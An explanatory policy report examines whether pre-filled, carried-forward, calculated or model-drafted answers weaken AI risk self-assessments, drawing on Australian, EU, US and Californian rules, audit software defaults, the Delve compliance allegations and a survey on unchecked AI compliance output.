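# Whether pre-filled answers weaken AI risk self-assessments

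## What is an AI risk self-assessment, and who fills in the answers?

An AI risk self-assessment is an organisation's structured judgment of the risks of an AI system it builds or uses, usually made by filling in a form. Someone inside the organisation describes the system, works out who could be harmed and how badly, rates each risk, for example as low, medium or high, and writes down the reasons. Governments and companies also call it an "AI impact assessment" or an "AI risk assessment", and Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, found no agreement on whether the two are the same.

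Berrick consulted more than 60 companies for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, and describes four common steps. A company starts an assessment, gathers information about the AI system, weighs its risks against its benefits, and picks and tests ways of managing the risks. Privacy, legal, engineering and marketing staff may all take part, and companies increasingly repeat the assessment at several points in a system's life. Some laws, including in the European Union, require a version of it.

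A low risk rating tends to let a project go ahead with little more paperwork, while a higher one can bring extra safeguards, outside review or refusal. In Western Australia, for example, the government sends a project to an advisory board if any of its risks is still mid-range or higher after mitigation. The person filling in the form often works on the project, so low-risk answers also get their own project through faster.

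Many of these forms now come with pre-filled answers, which are already in the form when the assessor reaches the question and stand unless someone changes them. Pre-filling may save time and prevent slips, but it may also make people judge risk less well or give lower ratings. Researchers have run few experiments on AI assessments, so much of the evidence comes from related fields, such as auditing, and only partly applies.

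### The Australian government's form

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets rules for how federal agencies use technology, publishes one such assessment as a Word template that people fill in themselves. The instructions are in its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). According to the tool's *Introduction*, agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement the assessment requirement. They may also build the questions into their own process if it yields the same risk level or a higher one.

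The duty to self-assess covers uses of AI that could do more than insignificant harm, that materially influence administrative decisions, that deal with the public without human review, or that involve personal data. It generally doesn't cover tools such as grammar checkers. An assessing officer completes the form, and an approving officer signs it off. The assessing officer may be a risk specialist or a project officer from the team that wants the system. They start the assessment at the design stage and must finish it before deployment.

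Sections 1 and 2 are descriptive: the system's name, the lead agency, the type of technology, the problem it should solve, the alternatives without AI, the people it affects and the benefits. Section 3 holds the risk ratings. The officer considers eight risks, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* sets against five levels of consequence:

- less accessible or inclusive public services
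- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping or demeaning portrayals
- harm to people, businesses or the environment
- loss of privacy
- security problems arising from the data
- security problems arising from the system itself
- damage to the government's reputation or to public confidence

For each one, the officer picks a likelihood and a consequence, looks up the resulting risk level in a matrix, and explains the rating in writing. This level is the *inherent* risk, with only standard controls in place. *Residual* risk is what remains after the team adds new safeguards.

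An earlier matrix, from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, shows how the lookup works. It has five steps of likelihood, which run from rare through unlikely, possible and likely to almost certain. For each consequence, these likelihoods lead to each level:

| Consequence | Rated low if | Rated medium if | Rated high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | possible or less | likely or more | never |
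| Minor | unlikely or less | possible or more | never |
| Moderate | rare | anything from unlikely to likely | almost certain |
| Major | never | unlikely or less | possible or more |
| Severe | never | rare | unlikely or more |

Only six of the 25 combinations give a low rating, but changing one word can change the rating. A minor harm is rated medium if the officer considers it "possible" and low if the officer considers it "unlikely". Two further rules make the assessment more cautious. An officer in doubt must choose the higher rating, and the highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall one.

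If all eight risks are low, the approving officer can end the assessment at section 4. If any is medium or high, the assessing officer has to complete sections 5 to 12, change the system's scope or function until the risk is low, or abandon the project. So when seven risks are plainly low, the choice between "possible" and "unlikely" for the eighth decides whether anyone fills in eight more sections, on matters such as fairness, testing, privacy and avenues of appeal.

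If a system gets a high rating, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires a board or senior executive to govern it. The agency responsible must report the system to the Digital Transformation Agency if it goes ahead, and the system must be reviewed at least every 12 months. For a medium rating, agencies need only consider such governance.

If officers rate a risk low in section 3 of the form, they also don't have to list it in section 12. There, following the instructions on the Digital Transformation Agency's *10. Human-centred values* page, they list the risks they rated medium or high, note the safeguards, and choose a residual rating.

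### What the 2024 pilot changed

Twenty-one agencies volunteered to try a draft of the form between September and November 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports 43 assessments, of which 22 ended at the initial threshold stage and 14 went further. Agencies did not specify how far the other seven went. None of the 14 covered every section in the time available. Only two assessments produced a high rating.

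The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that 43% of survey responses mentioned rating the risks when asked which sections were particularly challenging. The draft's instructions were part of the problem. The agency's *3. Threshold assessment* told officers to count both existing and planned controls when they rated a risk, so a team could reach "low" because of a safeguard that did not yet exist. The current form has them rate inherent risk first. The draft also let a team amend its "risk controls" until the threshold result was low, whereas the current guidance mentions only amending scope or function.

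Less experienced officers in the pilot, who were filling in blank fields, tended to underrate risks or miss ones they did not know about, according to feedback that the Digital Transformation Agency collected. The agency lists this among the possible reasons why so few cases went past the threshold, since some that should have been rated as elevated risk may have been rated low. The evidence is thin, because the survey had only 23 responses and the pilot looked at the process of completing the form, not at whether the answers were right. But low ratings on a pre-filled form prove little about the effect of pre-filling unless one knows what the same people would have written on a blank form.

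One remedy it considered was a checklist of features that would automatically raise a system's rating above "low". Some participants wanted a digital version with business rules and branching questions, and several had already rebuilt the document in Microsoft Forms. Under both ideas, the form would determine some of the answers instead of the officer.

### Four kinds of pre-filled answer

**Template text** is wording written in advance for many organisations to use. Doctors' practices in Britain encounter it when they adopt AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Practices need a data protection impact assessment, and the BCS's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* advises them to get the latest approved one from the data protection officer, then "read, complete, and sign it". The document may already contain much of the judgment when the practice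 receives it.

A **carried-forward answer** comes from an earlier assessment or an earlier stage of the same process. When a team first registers an AI system in ServiceNow's workplace software, it can record the intended outcomes, the people affected, the system's autonomy and its use of data. The software then copies those responses into the impact assessment, and ServiceNow tells users on its *Perform impact assessment on an AI use case* page to review them before submitting. Answers can also carry forward on the Australian form without any special software, because agencies must re-validate an assessment when a system changes materially, and an officer who reopens last year's document finds every field already filled in.

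With a **calculated rating**, software derives the risk level from other answers. iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* that New South Wales has a spreadsheet that sorts government AI systems into risk categories. It automatically rates a public chatbot as high-risk if the chatbot collects sensitive personal information. The state's Office for AI expects assessments to take less than 30 minutes instead of days. Canada's federal scoring tool works the same way.

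A **model-drafted answer** is one that a language model has written. The clearest official example is a tool for assessing fraud risk rather than AI risk, the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*. Users upload documents about a British government scheme, and a language model drafts a preliminary fraud risk assessment, drawing on guides that the authority's experts selected. Fraud specialists then continue the assessment from that draft.

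The *keep rate* is the share of pre-filled answers that assessors leave unchanged. A high keep rate is not bad in itself, since assessors should keep correct answers. Instead of pre-filling an answer, a form can use a *required choice*, where the assessor must select one.

### Facts and judgments

It matters which answers are pre-filled. Nobody judges risk worse because the system's name, reference number and lead agency are already there. These are facts anyone can check, and retyping them only creates chances for error. But "low risk" is a judgment about how likely a harm is and how much it would matter, and the assessor is there to make that judgment.

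The line between facts and judgments is not always clear, because some factual answers also determine the risk rating. TrustArc, which sells privacy software, sets an AI risk level by counting risk factors: two or more make the risk high, one makes it medium, and none makes it low. But in the matrix on TrustArc's *AI Inherent Risk* page, a "no" on the indicator for AI use makes the AI risk low regardless of how many factors are present. A reviewer can adjust the likelihood, but a wrong "no" in that field would still have the same effect as a wrong rating, while looking like a clerical detail.

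### Default effect and automation bias

Two tendencies could lead an assessor to leave a bad answer unchanged. The *default effect* is people's tendency to choose an option more often because it takes effect if they do nothing. *Automation bias* is their tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, so that they miss what the machine misses or accept what it gets wrong. The British government's *Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* gives the example of someone who writes a report with a generative AI tool and forgets, or has no time, to check it for accuracy.

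The default effect and automation bias have different triggers. The default effect can occur without a machine, as when a colleague's "low" from last year is already in the field and the assessor leaves it there. An assessor facing an empty field can still show automation bias by asking a chatbot, getting "low" and typing it in. A model-drafted answer already in the form can trigger both at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one influenced the assessor. They also need different remedies, because emptying the field removes the default but doesn't reduce trust in the chatbot.

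### What "hollowing out" would look like

The fear is that pre-filled answers allow a form to be completed without anyone judging anything. This fear covers three different problems, each of which could be observed.

Answers may stay the same when the facts change. One can test for this by comparing a system's form before and after it gains a new data source or a new group of users. Under the Australian guidance, officers should revise earlier answers in these cases. A stale answer can also overstate the risk, as when a team stops using sensitive data but leaves last year's "high" in place.

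Ratings may be lower on average than the facts warrant, which is called *downward bias*. If half the ratings are too high and half are too low by the same amount, the assessments are poor but not biased downward. Detecting this bias requires an outside standard, such as independent experts who rate the same systems from the same facts. The Australian pilot suggests that it can occur without pre-filled answers, since inexperienced officers underrated risks on a form they had filled in themselves.

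With pre-filled answers, the written reasons may no longer come from the assessor. Researchers at the ANU School of Cybernetics already measure something similar in the statements that Australian agencies must publish about their use of AI. Many agencies adopted the official model statement almost whole, according to the school's *APS AI tracker* page. The researchers calculate how much of each statement, by length, is neither template language nor shared with other agencies, as the school's *About this tracker* explains. Of the 112 statements listed in the school's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, the most templated had 0% wording of its own. Anyone with a set of completed risk assessments could run the same calculation on the reasons, but it would not show whether the ratings were wrong. A doctors' practice that signs an approved assessment of the exact AI scribe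 it is installing may have written none of the reasons and still have the right answer.

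## Which answers do laws and company policies presume?

A law can supply an answer before anyone opens a form. If it lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, an organisation with such a system starts from "high" and must give reasons for any other rating. Lawyers call this a *presumption*, a conclusion that holds until someone shows otherwise. A pre-filled answer also stands unless someone changes it, but the law can also set how much work a change takes and who has to do it, which is known as the *burden of justification*.

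The burden of proof matters because the people closest to a project usually want it to go ahead. They must argue for a lower rating if high risk is presumed, but they can stay silent if low risk is presumed. Anyone who suspects a danger must then argue for a higher rating, often while knowing less about the system. An assessor who never questions the presumption will be too cautious when it is high risk and not cautious enough when it is low risk.

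### The EU's list and the way off it

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others have uses listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. The Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, from *deployers*, who use it.

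A system on the list counts as high-risk from the start, but its provider can take it out of that category. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Meeting any one of four conditions is enough. The system must be intended to:

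- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a human has already done
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepare the ground for an assessment in one of the listed fields

The exemption does not apply to a listed system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or behaviour. Such a system is always high-risk.

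The provider decides alone whether its system qualifies. Under Article 6(4) it must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the documentation if a national authority asks. If a company decides that its tool for summarising job applications only does preparatory work, the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality and testing don't apply unless an authority later disagrees. If authorities find a mislabelled system, they can reclassify it and fine a provider that mislabelled it to avoid the rules.

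A provider can more easily avoid the duty to document by reading Annex III narrowly and concluding that its tool isn't covered, since the duty applies only to systems that fall under that list. The company with the summarising tool could call it general office software. That would present a judgment about risk as a factual answer, much like the "no" on TrustArc's indicator for AI use.

Guidance could leave less room for such readings. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The opening part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the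 Act authoritatively. Providers may still use the examples as templates. A provider whose product resembles a "not high-risk" example can copy its reasoning, which saves effort if the two are alike but misleads if they differ in who they affect.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 amended the Act to make it easier to comply with. Providers can still exempt their own systems, but they now have to register less information about them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the adopted text of the amendments, no longer requires the entry for an exempted system to include a short summary of the grounds for considering it not high-risk, or a list of the countries where it is available. The provider still registers its name and contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition it relies on for the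 exemption.

The stated aim is to reduce costs without weakening protection, since the provider must still document its full assessment and authorities can request it. But the saving looks small, because a provider that has already written the assessment could summarise it in a few minutes. Without the summary, a member of the public can see that a provider claims its system performs "a narrow procedural task", but not why it thinks so. An authority also has less information for deciding which of many exempted systems to investigate. Published summaries might well have become boilerplate, as many of the Australian agencies' AI statements did, but researchers could at least have measured that.

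The amendments also presume that an AI system is not a safety component of a product if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The next paragraph of the Act overrides this presumption if the system's failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore has to consider what happens when the system fails, because relying only on a description such as "service efficiency" could lead to the wrong answer.

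Most of this does not apply yet. The amendments delayed the high-risk rules for listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems covered through product law, the rules now start on 2 August 2028. The rules will not cover systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, although high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is therefore too early to count how often providers will exempt themselves, or how often they will be wrong to do so.

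### Reusing answers under Article 27

If a system stays in the high-risk category, some of its deployers must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use it. Article 27 applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they risk, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if those harms occur.

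Unlike the Australian form, Article 27 doesn't require a low, medium or high rating, so downward bias would be harder to spot. It would appear as risks that the deployer omits or understates, and an inspector would need to know which risks belonged in the assessment.

Paragraph 2 of the article lets deployers carry answers forward in similar cases, either from a previous fundamental rights assessment or from an existing assessment by the provider. A provider's assessment calls for particular care, because the provider sells the system and may know little about the people a given deployer will use it on. If a city council and a private insurer buy the same software for sorting requests, the technical description will suit both, but the consequences of a wrongly sorted request will differ.

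Article 27 requires the deployer to update the information if it considers that any required element has changed or gone out of date, but sets no deadline for checking. An old answer can therefore stand until somebody in the organisation notices a change. The Australian rules, by contrast, require a review of high-risk systems at least every 12 months.

Paragraph 4 covers reuse of a *data protection impact assessment*, which EU privacy law requires when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The original wording treated the fundamental rights assessment as a complement to this document. The amended version lets the deployer cross-reference or copy relevant parts of it in the fundamental rights assessment, if those parts already meet one of Article 27's obligations.

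Copying facts makes sense because both documents describe the same software processing the same data, and two separately written descriptions may contradict each other. It makes less sense to copy judgments that were made about a different question. A data protection assessment might rightly find little risk of a leak because the data are encrypted. That finding doesn't show whether the software will reject disabled applicants more often than others, yet a deployer in a hurry could paste in the whole section on risks and feel that it had covered the subject.

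DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan document, combines the two assessments. It starts with one description of the project, its data and the AI system, then considers separately whether a DPIA and a FRIA are necessary. The Catalan data protection authority has also released a free desktop program for deployers. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the program rates four risk indicators for each affected right, so a deployer that uses it will produce ratings that Article 27 doesn't require.

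Article 27(5) also requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, to develop a questionnaire template, "including through an automated tool". The template is still a draft, which the Commission announced on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office is also recruiting deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. After adopting the template, the Commission plans to offer it as an automated tool on its information website.

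An "automated" tool could skip irrelevant questions, which would leave the judging to the deployer, or it could suggest likely harms or insert standard safeguards, which would pre-fill the answers that matter most. The Commission has said only that the tool will let deployers fill in the template easily. Deployers covered by Article 27 will have to use the finished template and submit it to the authorities, so a poor suggested answer could end up in assessments across the Union.

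### Presumed high-impact uses in the US government

The United States has had a presumption of high risk in place for long enough to count some results. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 to speed up their use of AI. The memorandum took effect on 3 April 2025, according to *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The previous administration had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, but the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a single category, "high-impact AI", for uses that need closer checks.

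The memorandum treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on certain interests. These include employment, access to government services, human health, public safety and critical infrastructure, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The memorandum also names specific uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including some in medicine and law enforcement. Its entry on federal jobs covers screening applicants, setting pay, managing performance, promotion and dismissal, as quoted in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, OPM.

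An agency can rebut the presumption by determining that a particular use doesn't meet the definition. According to the OPM guidance, an agency official must then notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The memorandum thus requires a reason on file, as the EU does, and leaves the decision to the organisation that wants to use the system. The White House describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", though it also expects them to mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI.

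The public list of federal AI uses gives a rough idea of how often agencies decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a rebuilt version of the 2025 list, contains 445 high-impact uses, the same number Government Executive (2026) reported. It also contains 110 uses labelled as presumed high-impact but not high-impact.

If all 445 high-impact uses were on the memorandum's list, agencies rebutted the presumption in 110 of 555 cases (445 + 110), or about 20%. The true share is higher if some of the 445 were not on the list, since they may have qualified under the general definition instead. If we treat the presumption as a pre-filled answer of "high-impact", agencies kept that answer in at most about 80% of cases. They were therefore willing to change it in some cases, even though doing so meant writing a justification.

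The figure doesn't show whether the changes were right. It also leaves out any listed use that an agency failed to recognise as listed. Some rebutted cases may be missing too, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify certain uses of common commercial products as a group but required them to report any high-impact use individually. Deciding that such a product isn't high-impact can therefore also remove it from public view.

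One rebuttal shows how difficult these decisions are to check. The US health department's ACF Horizons tool extracts information from notices about families separated at the border. FedScoop reported that the department had listed it as "safety-impacting" the year before. In the new inventory, the department presumed the tool was high-impact but determined that it was not, because it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices".

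That reason is almost the same as the EU's "narrow procedural task". It describes the tool's task, but the definition depends on how people use the output. The reason may still be correct, because if staff read every notice themselves, the extracted data might not be a principal basis for any decision. However, the department also expects the tool to allow quicker checks on whether border officials have shared essential data, and faster follow-up when something is missing. If staff rely on the tool for this, an overlooked detail could delay help for a separated family.

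Agencies also organise the decision differently. According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy set up a working group on high-impact AI, while the Department of Labor has an impact assessment form that it continually reviews. FedScoop also found that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses. Some of this variation must come from their different work, since a space agency and a benefits agency run different systems. But if two agencies classified the same system differently, readers couldn't tell from the inventory alone which had judged it better.

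California has a stricter kind of list. Privacy regulations that took effect there in January 2026 name activities that present a significant risk, such as selling personal information or using automated technology for important decisions about jobs or loans. A business covered by the rules must assess each of these activities, even if it argues that its own version is harmless. The presumption of risk only makes the assessment mandatory, and the business still weighs the risks against the benefits itself. It may reuse an assessment made for another law if that assessment meets California's requirements.

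### When developers cannot rule a danger out

Companies that build the most capable AI models have sometimes presumed high risk when they were uncertain, instead of relying on a list. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, designed for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. Its policy at the time was to treat a model as over the threshold for these safeguards unless testing showed otherwise.

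OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI did this without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Here a company must show that a model is safe enough for weaker safeguards. If evidence is missing, the higher rating applies, as it does on the Australian form when there is doubt. Under the opposite rule, a company that tested less would find less danger and could apply fewer safeguards.

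Still, both were self-assessments. The companies wrote the thresholds, could rewrite them, and decided how much evidence was enough to rule out a danger. The higher rating led them to add safeguards but didn't stop them from releasing either product. It is easier for a company to give a cautious answer when that means some extra engineering work than when it means abandoning the product, and these two cases don't show what either company would do if the consequences were much greater.

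### Would simpler rules leave more time for judgment?

Supporters of simplification have a reasonable case. The European Parliament and Council argue in their text that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and slightly larger ones face similar difficulties. A firm with ten employees may have one person to write the privacy assessment, the technical documentation and everything else. Less time retyping descriptions would give that person more time to think about who could get hurt.

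The original Act already let small and medium-sized firms provide technical documentation on a simplified form, which the bodies that certify AI systems must accept. The amendments extend this option to the slightly larger firms. All these firms must still meet the same level of protection, which matters because a small company can sell a hiring tool that affects thousands of people. The legislators cite experience and consultations with stakeholders, but the regulation gives no figures for the hours saved or any effect on the quality of assessments.

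Critics want the existing rules enforced in full, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support this. Their objection to simplifying the rules is strongest where a change removes a check and saves little work, as with the deleted summary of grounds. It is weaker against cross-references to a description of the same data, because writing a second version adds work and perhaps errors. Relying on a provider's assessment is a harder case, because it can let a deployer skip either pointless repetition or the only part of the job that required knowledge of the people affected.

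The legislators treated templates inconsistently. They dropped a planned compulsory template for how providers monitor systems after sale, partly so that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisation, and asked the Commission for a voluntary one instead. But they kept the compulsory template for fundamental rights assessments, where local circumstances matter at least as much.

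## How does compliance software supply risk answers?

Most assessors find the answer on a screen, whatever a law presumes. The software maker decides what is already in the field and how much work it takes to change it. Financial auditors have used such screens for years, and the software manuals describe them in detail.

An auditor's risk assessment works much like the Australian form. The auditor takes one area of the accounts, such as stock or payroll, and gives two ratings to each *assertion* behind the figures, for instance that the stock exists. *Inherent risk* is the chance of a serious error if the client had no controls against it, and *control risk* is the chance that the client's controls fail to stop one. Together they give the *risk of material misstatement*, which helps determine how much checking the auditor does. A low rating therefore saves work here too, but the auditor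 comes from an outside firm and has no project of their own to get approved.

### One "Yes" and a set of locked answers

Thomson Reuters' *Step 2*, a help page for the company's audit software, describes a screen with five questions for each area of the accounts. The first is whether to use a ready-made set of audit procedures. If the auditor selects "Yes", the software fills in the remaining answers and locks them. The procedures are based on assumptions about risk that suit many small private companies, and a "Help me decide" link shows those assumptions.

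Pre-filled answers make a routine audit quick, but they also replace several judgments with a single judgment about whether the client fits the assumptions behind them. An auditor who opens the link and compares the client with those assumptions gets the same answers as one who clicks "Yes" without looking.

The lock prevents an auditor from changing one inconvenient "high" to "low", but it also makes small disagreements laborious to record. Suppose a family-run shop fits every assumption about stock, except that it has just moved half its goods into a warehouse it doesn't own. To record that, the auditor has to answer "No" and complete the whole area by hand. Thomson Reuters does not use this question in titles released since November 2011.

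An auditor who answers "No" rates inherent risk and control risk for each assertion, and the software calculates the risk of material misstatement. The auditor can override the result, but Thomson Reuters recommends keeping it. The software then suggests an audit approach, which the company leaves auditors to accept or replace on their own judgment.

Recommending a rating is easier to defend than locking it. The auditor has made both judgments and the software only combines them, so two auditors who make the same judgments will get the same result. But an auditor who wants a low rating can still get one by lowering the inputs. A reviewer would find that harder to notice than an override, because the final rating would match the calculation.

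### A red border around disagreement

Caseware, another maker of audit software, lets each firm decide whether to automate its ratings. If a firm does, its auditors can load the software's ratings by choosing "Proposed" from a menu, according to Caseware's *Automation of risk assessments and audit responses*. If an auditor then overrides a rating in the main worksheet, the software puts a red border around it and keeps the original in a pop-up note.

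A manager reviewing the worksheet can go straight to the changed ratings and ask about each one, which is a good way to catch someone who has lowered a rating to save work. But the border marks only changed ratings, so a rating that an auditor considered carefully and kept looks the same as one that nobody read. If the software has got something wrong, the cells without a border most need attention. Some auditors might also keep a doubtful rating just to avoid being asked about it.

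A firm could also use the saved originals to check how often its auditors keep the proposed ratings, and whether their changes mostly raise or lower them. If nearly all the changes lower the ratings, either the software is too cautious or the auditors are not cautious enough, and the firm could review some files to find out which.

Someone also has to decide what the software proposes when its inputs conflict. Caseware's worksheet uses the highest rating, so if one risk to the stock figure is high and another is low, the software proposes "high". The separate window for an individual risk uses the lowest control risk. In Caseware's example, a risk affects two assertions, one with high control risk and one with low, and the software enters "low". Caseware's reason is that no risk should have a higher control risk than the item it belongs to.

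This can change the result. Under the sample scoring in Caseware's documentation, medium inherent risk and low control risk make the overall risk low. An auditor who looks only at that window could therefore see "low" for a risk without knowing that a lenient rule produced the rating and that the client's controls over one of the two assertions are weak.

AI risk products such as TrustArc's and ServiceNow's also calculate ratings or copy earlier answers. An organisation choosing such a product would benefit from knowing whether it keeps the original answer after an override, and which rating it uses when two conflict. A record of overrides would probably be more useful in AI risk assessment than in auditing, because the assessor often has a stake in the project.

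### The accusations against Delve

Some people fear that customers will click through this kind of software without judging anything. In 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, an American start-up, of selling a product that worked this way.

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The company sold software for obtaining security certifications. The main one was SOC 2, a report in which an independent accountant examines whether a company has the security measures it claims to have. Large customers often want to see this report before they buy.

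In late December 2025, someone emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, alleging that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to clients' audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik wrote to clients a few days later, confirming that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. Kaushik called the email's claims falsified and assured clients that their reports were valid.

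*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published on 19 March, set out the accusations at length. DeepDelver worked for one of the clients and had compared notes with users at others. They alleged that the software came with finished policies, minutes of board meetings that never happened, and a risk assessment that clients completed by adopting ten default risks. According to DeepDelver, every customer got the same ten and could complete the company-wide forms by clicking "accept" on each.

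The author admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. When a potential customer sent a security questionnaire, Delve's AI drew on the same policies to answer about 70% of it. Its answers included a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack on the company's systems) that had never taken place.

DeepDelver counted how many of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained particular sentences, and found one about security software on employees' devices in 493 of them. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* misreports this as 493 of the 494 reports being near-identical. The shared sentence is weak evidence of fraud, since any supplier's template would produce reports with sentences in common.

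DeepDelver has stronger evidence from the 259 reports in which auditors are supposed to test every security measure over a period of time. All 259 stated, in a sentence missing the same word, that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because no incidents had occurred. All 259 also stated that there had been no significant changes to people or roles, which is hard to believe of that many start-ups. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own systems, though this doesn't prove that nobody checked those conclusions before signing.

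Delve denied the allegations within days. According to AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*, Delve said that, like other compliance platforms, it provided "templates to help teams document their processes", and that "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". DeepDelver replied that Delve had only changed the label and was shifting the blame to customers. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, and that several clients had announced they were moving to rival platforms.

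In early April Delve published a longer defence. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said that it had never signed an audit report and that independent auditors were responsible for reviewing the evidence and issuing the final certifications. The company also referred to ongoing cybersecurity and forensic investigations. By then it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed it. WeMoral reports that a class action followed. The lawsuit's claims are also allegations until a court rules on them, and the loss of a backer doesn't establish what was in the reports.

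### Why clients might keep a default risk

Whether Delve's ten defaults were "templates" or "pre-filled evidence" depends on whether clients could complete the task just by clicking to accept them. DeepDelver alleges that they could, which would make the defaults pre-filled answers, whatever Delve called them. If clients had to write down their own risks before the software marked the task as complete, the defaults were only examples.

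The author says their company noticed that the policies were wrong but kept them because correcting them properly would have taken a week. The case is therefore different from an extreme default effect. A reminder to review the answers before submitting, like the one ServiceNow gives its users, would have made no difference. Less text to correct might have helped, as might an auditor who would reject an inaccurate policy.

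The case is weak evidence on whether pre-filling lowers risk ratings. The leaked documents are audit reports, so they don't show how many clients kept all ten default risks or how severe they rated those risks. There is also no group of similar companies that started from a blank form to compare them with. The ten shared risks could be a reasonable list for hundreds of small software companies that rent the same cloud services, and a founder with no security training might have thought of only three.

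Possible fraud makes the case even harder to interpret. If the auditors approved whatever they received, clients had little reason to correct the forms, and the lack of a real check was mostly to blame. If Delve is right that independent auditors reviewed the evidence, its forms went through the same kind of check as anyone else's. The two sides disagree about whether that review took place, so the case doesn't show how much harm the pre-filled forms did by themselves.

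Clients may have to answer for forms that a supplier filled in. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies may be liable if the certifications they relied on are flawed. An officer who signs a pre-filled AI assessment is in a similar position, since the supplier wrote the answers but the officer approved them.

### Fines and unchecked AI output

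DeepDelver complained that Delve's product contained hardly any AI. Compliance teams at many large companies now use a great deal of it, and a 2026 survey by Enhesa, a firm that tracks changes in regulation, linked unchecked AI output to fines. The survey covered 273 senior decision-makers in compliance, risk, legal, sustainability, and health and safety, all at multinationals with 5,000 or more employees.

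EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) reports that 40% of surveyed teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Of the teams that skip verification entirely, 37% reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of the others. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) covered the survey in mid-October, and *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026) repeated the nearly threefold difference in November.

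The headline in EHS Today presents the fines as a result of skipping the checks, which the survey can't establish. An understaffed team may skip checks and also miss filing deadlines, and would then be fined more often even if all the AI guidance were correct. Companies in heavily regulated industries have more rules to break and more guidance to check. The fines may also have come first. A company that has just been fined might turn to AI in a hurry, or it might start checking carefully, which would make the survey understate the benefit of checking.

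Respondents also reported on themselves, and those who admit to skipping all checks may be more willing to admit to fines. The 37% figure is less certain if that group was small. If it were 30 of the 273 teams, for example, 37% would be 11 teams, and chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 22% to 54%. Enhesa also has a commercial interest in the subject, because companies that distrust unchecked AI guidance have more reason to pay for a specialist's advice.

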